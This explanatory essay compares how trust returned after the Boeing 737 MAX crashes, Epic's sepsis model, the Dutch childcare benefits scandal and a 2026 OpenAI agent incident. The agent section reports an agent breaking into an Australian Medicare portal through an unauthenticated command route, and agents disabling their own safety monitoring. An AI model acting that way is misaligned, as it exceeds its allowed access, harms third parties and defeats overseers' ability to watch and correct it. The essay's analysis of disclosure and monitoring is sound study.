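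These checks are good evidence that Boeing fixed MCAS, but they covered only part of what makes an airliner safe. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug fell off an Alaska Airlines MAX minutes after take-off, for reasons unrelated to MCAS. Improvements to the plane also continued long after its return. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's approval of the largest model in October 2026 triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

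### What passengers said and what they did

In a survey reported by the Los Angeles Times (2019), at least 20% of US travellers said they would definitely avoid the Boeing 737 MAX for its first six months back in service. More than 40% said they would take a more expensive or less convenient flight to avoid it. Ipsos (2020) surveyed 1,005 American adults three weeks after the FAA approved the redesign, and found that 26% were likely to fly on the plane right away and 57% were unlikely to. When asked about flying on it after it had been back in service for six months, 37% said they were likely to and 45% unlikely.

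American Airlines flew 14 Boeing 737 MAX flights between 29 December and 4 January, and all but one were more than 90% full, according to Skift (2021). American had told passengers about the plane and let them change flights for free. It was a holiday week and some passengers were aviation enthusiasts, so the full flights alone are not strong evidence of renewed confidence. But United Airlines ended a similar offer a few months later because, a spokesperson told TravelGumbo, "Swaps were minimal."

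The poll results help explain the difference. Even before the pandemic, 44% of respondents never flew for personal reasons, so many of them were not potential passengers. When Ipsos asked people to rank nine considerations in buying a ticket, 41% put price first and 64% put the aircraft's maker or model in the bottom three. When asked how much confidence they had in the MAX, 44% were not sure. People without a firm opinion can easily tell a pollster that they would avoid a plane and then never check which plane they have booked.

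Full flights therefore show that passengers relied on the plane, but they are weaker evidence that passengers trusted it. Passengers had no way to judge the new software, though 53% had at least a little confidence that the FAA puts safety first when it decides whether a plane is fit to fly. Some may have been confident in the plane because they were confident in the regulator.

Some passengers still cared which plane they flew on. *Why a Boeing 737 Max filter on Kayak spiked in usage* (McCarthy, 2024) reports that in the days after a door plug fell off a 737 MAX, people used Kayak's aircraft filter for MAX planes 15 times as much as usual on the travel website. But few people may have used the filter even then, and those who did may not have given up a cheaper ticket to avoid the plane.

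### A sepsis alarm that hospitals installed before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for medical records, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They could choose the score that triggered an alert, but the model was proprietary, and they had little besides Epic's own figures to judge it by. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

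In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert score within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of all patients, and only about 12% of those had sepsis.

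Doctors were already finding many of the same sepsis patients without the model. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, so it could have prompted earlier treatment for at most 7% of all patients with sepsis, while staff had to deal with alerts on nearly 7,000 patients.

The model was erratic elsewhere too, which suggests that one hospital's poor result wasn't just bad luck. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, ranging from slightly worse than a coin flip to about as good as Epic had reported. One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order may raise the alarm after the doctor has noticed the problem.

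Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At each health system, they set the score that triggered an alert so that the new version caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

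| Health system | AUROC | Alert score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version of the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, and 7–14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version was better at every site. Unlike the old one, it also worked reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

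The result is less impressive when all cases are counted, as in the last column of the table. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then. At Michigan, these were 30% of the cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases in time. Doctors may spot many of the excluded cases without help, since those patients are already very ill when they arrive.

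False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to investigate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The alert scores in the table differ so much that a hospital using another's score could miss many more cases than it expected. For example, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's score of 37.

This is good evidence that the predictions improved, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died. The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was, because a doctor who receives one may order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

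The study also does not show whether doctors trusted the new version more. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the poor Michigan results were published. Those still using the original may have found switching expensive, or tested it on their own patients and been satisfied.

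### What the risk score did in the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. During the 2010s it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back sums that ruined many of them. An algorithm was only one of the causes, though people often describe this as a scandal about an algorithm.

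From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past childcare benefit applications to score new ones for risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff were not told why an application's score was high. Parents could not see or correct their scores.

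The debts were so large because of how officials and judges read the law. For example, a parent who received €9,000 in a year but could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her share of the fees could lose her right to the whole allowance and owe €9,000 (invented figures). The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the authority to reduce the allowance in proportion.

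Officials made things worse through decisions that did not require a model to score families. In one notorious case, they stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they suspected the agency that arranged the families' childcare, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. They also refused affordable repayment plans to parents they had labelled, often on thin evidence, as acting with intent or gross negligence.

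The model affected who came under suspicion, but the law and the officials largely determined what happened next. If the authority had picked applications at random, foreign parents would not have faced extra checks because of the score, but a parent with a small gap in her records would still have owed everything. If the law had demanded only the €300, a biased score would still have been wrong, but the debts would have been far smaller. Officials would also have cleared many parents if they had listened to them and read their documents.

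A parliamentary inquiry called the result "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim and cancelled or took over many of their debts. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

To seek compensation, parents had to deal with the state again. They applied to a body within the finance ministry, which was also responsible for the tax authority, and many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Parents can still be afraid to claim another benefit after a payment has acknowledged the wrong done to them, so the amounts paid out don't measure whether they trust the government again.

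In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms, in which agencies describe what an algorithm is for, which data it uses and how staff are involved. With such a register, a journalist or a parent could have learned in 2013 that the risk model existed, but it would not have shown a parent her own score or reduced her debt. The register also has to be complete to be useful, and in 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 5% of the 433 AI systems it counted in central government were listed.

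A second case suggests that removing the offending input from the tax authority's model did not fix the wider problem or lead other agencies to test their own models. In 2023 journalists reported that the Dutch student finance agency was far more likely to accuse students with a migration background of grant fraud. The algorithm the agency used to choose whom to investigate did not use nationality, but it did use facts such as the type of education and how far students lived from their parents. An inquiry found that the process had indirectly discriminated. In 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

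### An AI agent in someone else's computers

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and messages.

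The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Services Australia, which runs Medicare, was neither a user nor an operator of this agent. It had not agreed to anything, and it could not see what the agent was doing, change the agent's instructions or switch it off. It could fix the weakness in its portal, but apparently did not know about the weakness until OpenAI wrote in September.

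| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| News reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but may have found it earlier. Better monitoring of agents would have shortened the first delay, which ended only when OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs. A legal deadline for notification could shorten the second. Australia was partly responsible for the third. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness.

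Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

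By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior.

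Publishing incidents gives outsiders information they couldn't get otherwise, and a company that admits to 19 incidents may be more honest than one that admits to none. But outsiders can't tell from a list of incidents whether agents are becoming safer, because the number depends on how hard the company looks and what it decides to publish. A drop in the number could mean better agents or weaker monitoring. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to plant known misbehaviour among the agents' runs and count how much of it the monitoring caught. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring was a step toward this.

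There is no evidence yet that Australian officials or patients have regained confidence. The planned law suggests the government does not want to depend on voluntary disclosure.

### What each remedy repaired

The table compares the evidence on performance with the evidence on confidence.

| Case | Did the system improve? | Did confidence return? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes for MCAS, which several regulators reviewed | Passengers flew, though many had told pollsters they would not |
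| Epic sepsis model | Yes for prediction, with no evidence yet on deaths | Hospitals use both versions, and doctors' trust is unknown |
| Dutch childcare benefits | The court ended the all-or-nothing rule, but another agency's algorithm also discriminated | Payments to parents do not show it |
| OpenAI agent | OpenAI extended its monitoring, and later incidents still occurred | No evidence so far |

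Disclosure helped most when the person who received it could act on it in time. Services Australia could fix the flaw in its portal once it knew about it. But when people have only seconds to react, warning them of a danger is a poor substitute for removing it. The Ethiopian pilots flew after the FAA had ordered the revised procedure, and they still could not save the plane.

Independent retesting provided the best evidence of improvement, and in Epic's case it also exposed the failure. The Michigan researchers could test the model without access to its workings because they had its scores and the patients' outcomes, as did any hospital using it. Outsiders could not have tested the Dutch model this way, because the tax authority held both the scores and the files.

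A redesign can return control to the people using a system. Pilots can overpower the new MCAS, and the second version of Epic's model lets each hospital fit it to its own patients. The Dutch court's 2019 ruling gave officials similar control without changing any software, by letting them match a demand to the size of a parent's mistake. No comparable change could have given Services Australia control over OpenAI's agent, because only OpenAI could restrict what the agent was able to reach.

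*Compensation* addresses past harm but is weak evidence that a company will prevent future harm. Boeing's 2021 settlement came to $2.5 billion, including about $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. In return, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing also took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws. In 2024, prosecutors said Boeing had failed to make promised changes (Fortune, 2025). A further deal in 2025 included another $445 million for the families and let Boeing avoid prosecution (a second Fortune report, 2025). Large payments can give a company a reason to prevent another failure, but someone still has to check that it has done so.

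People sometimes kept relying on a system, or returned to it, without evidence that it had improved. Zhang (2020), in *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, found no significant avoidance of the MAX in bookings on two airline routes, months before the FAA approved the redesign. Those travellers may have assumed that regulators would keep the plane grounded until it was safe, or may not have noticed the aircraft type. The hospitals that kept Epic's original model had less excuse, because they could have tested it on their own patients.

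A better system also failed to restore stated confidence, at least at first. When Ipsos ran its poll, the MAX had just passed an unusually thorough review, but most respondents still said they were unlikely to board it. More of them were willing to consider it after six months in service. For people who could not judge the repair themselves, a record of safe flights seems to have mattered more than the review.
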